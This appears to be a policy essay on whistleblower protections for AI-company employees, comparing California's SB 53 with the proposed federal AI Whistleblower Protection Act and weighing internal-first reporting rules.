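Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found in a December 2025 investigation that legislators had replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and 5, 2025, and limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The changes came so late that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

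Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a crystal ball to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. An expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, replied that the aim was a balance. He said that if too many people could claim protection, more might use it unfairly against companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. Asked about the late changes, he said he couldn't remember the details.

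The critics are right about who lost protection, but the Public Press understates how much remains. Its comparison with other safety laws marks SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. But the law protects a covered employee who reasonably believes, even without proof, that a foreseeable catastrophic risk poses a danger, so the employee can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Rosenberg's objection still has force, because few engineers can say whether a failure would injure 20 people or 200.

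Gandhi's argument about secrets is weak. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, but not to the public, so covering contractors wouldn't have allowed them to give secrets to a competitor. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law for its secure channel and for making companies tell employees about their rights. That notice could help by itself, since many of the AI workers AIWI interviewed didn't know how their employer's system worked.

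No official figures yet show how often employees have used SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that office has reviewed. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't simply request them. The summary won't count reports made inside companies, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish those numbers, so outsiders still won't know how many concerns reached a board.

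### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles health, education and labour. The bill would cover a much wider range of concerns than SB 53, but it would do less to bring them to directors.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
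|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees in safety roles; all employees for violations of law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| How serious must a danger be? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific", with no minimum number |
| Who can receive a report? | People inside the company with authority, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | People inside the company with authority, the US Attorney General, regulators, Congress |
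| Must companies run an anonymous channel? | Yes, if they are large developers | No |
| Must directors see reports? | At least quarterly | No |
| Does it protect going public? | No | No |

An employee who won a retaliation case under the bill could get their job back with double back pay. Companies couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

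Supporters of the bill want to change some of its wording. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object most strongly to a phrase that protects reports of a danger only where the company has failed "to appropriately respond". The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could cite even a token response as a defence. The phrase would also push employees to complain internally and wait before going to a regulator, because otherwise the company might have had nothing to respond to.

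Gitau and colleagues would also have courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. A case from OpenAI shows why timing matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. A presumption of retaliation would make OpenAI produce its evidence, though it wouldn't settle who is right.

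Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill helps only after someone has spoken. It makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know this may stay silent. The SEC's rules for financial whistleblowers go further and prohibit even imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the agency. One such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. The bill also doesn't say clearly whether taking back equity counts as retaliation, a serious omission in an industry that pays people largely in shares.

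Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October the House had passed its version but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), so the amendment could not yet have become law.

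A separate proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, could weaken California's rules. The draft, from Rep. Obernolte's office, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the final version overrode SB 53's reporting rules, employees across the country could gain protection, but OpenAI's directors could lose their guaranteed quarterly reports.

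### Should employees have to report internally first?

Companies have good reasons to want to hear concerns first. An engineer who has seen only half of a test's results may not know that another team has the rest. A colleague can explain this within an hour and prevent a false alarm in a newspaper, which can hurt a company's reputation for years. If the engineer is right, only the company can stop a launch the same evening. Wilson and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, agree that internal reporting makes early correction more likely.

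Security is an even better reason to raise a concern inside the company first. Someone who announces that a company guards its model weights badly also tells thieves which company to target. Software researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and AI employees could reasonably do the same.

Transformer reported that executives also fear staff will release trade secrets under the cover of whistleblowing and make the company unmanageable. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. They argue that a finding of serious risk isn't necessarily a secret even if the testing method is, and that an employee can give the sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence. This convincingly answers companies that resist reports to government. Wilson and colleagues don't try to answer the companies' objection to press leaks, since they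 would keep the ban on disclosing trade secrets to the public.

But an internal report also tips off managers that the company has a critic, which gives them time to restrict the employee's access, look for a rule the employee has broken, or launch the product. The company chooses who judges the complaint and may be the defendant if the employee sues. These risks are smallest when the problem is a mistake nobody wanted and greatest when executives have already approved the conduct.

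A law can encourage internal reporting without making legal protection depend on it. The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive lets people report either internally or to a public authority, and requires companies to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. People can go public and stay protected if they have gone to the authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it would not help with every AI safety concern. Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in the federal bill for cases where reporting has failed, would be futile, or would come too late.

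I think this arrangement is better than a strict internal-first rule. Most employees would still start with the internal channel if it were good, so a company that had one would lose little. A company with a bad channel would know that employees it ignored could go to the authority, and then to the public if the authority didn't take appropriate action in time, without losing legal protection.

### Is there evidence that channel design changes behaviour?

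There is no evidence from AI companies on whether better channels would bring concerns back to the board. Testing this would require knowing how many concerns employees raised before and after a company changed its channel, how many reached directors, and how many of the people who later spoke publicly had tried the channel first. Even then, a rise in reports could mean either that employees trusted the channel more or that the company had become more dangerous.

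Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that well-built internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early, but he didn't cite a study. The research from other industries on why employees speak up or hold back measured their beliefs and did not compare reporting systems.

The most direct testimony comes from an anonymous AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues. For urgent and significant concerns, this person thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best, but added, "I would prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed." This is one person's prediction of what they would do, and they might act differently.

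OpenAI's record suggests that opening a channel isn't enough. The company has had an anonymous Integrity Line since 2024, but current and former staff have continued to take safety concerns to journalists. It's unclear whether there would have been more such stories without the line. OpenAI could help clarify this by publishing how many reports the line received and what happened to them.
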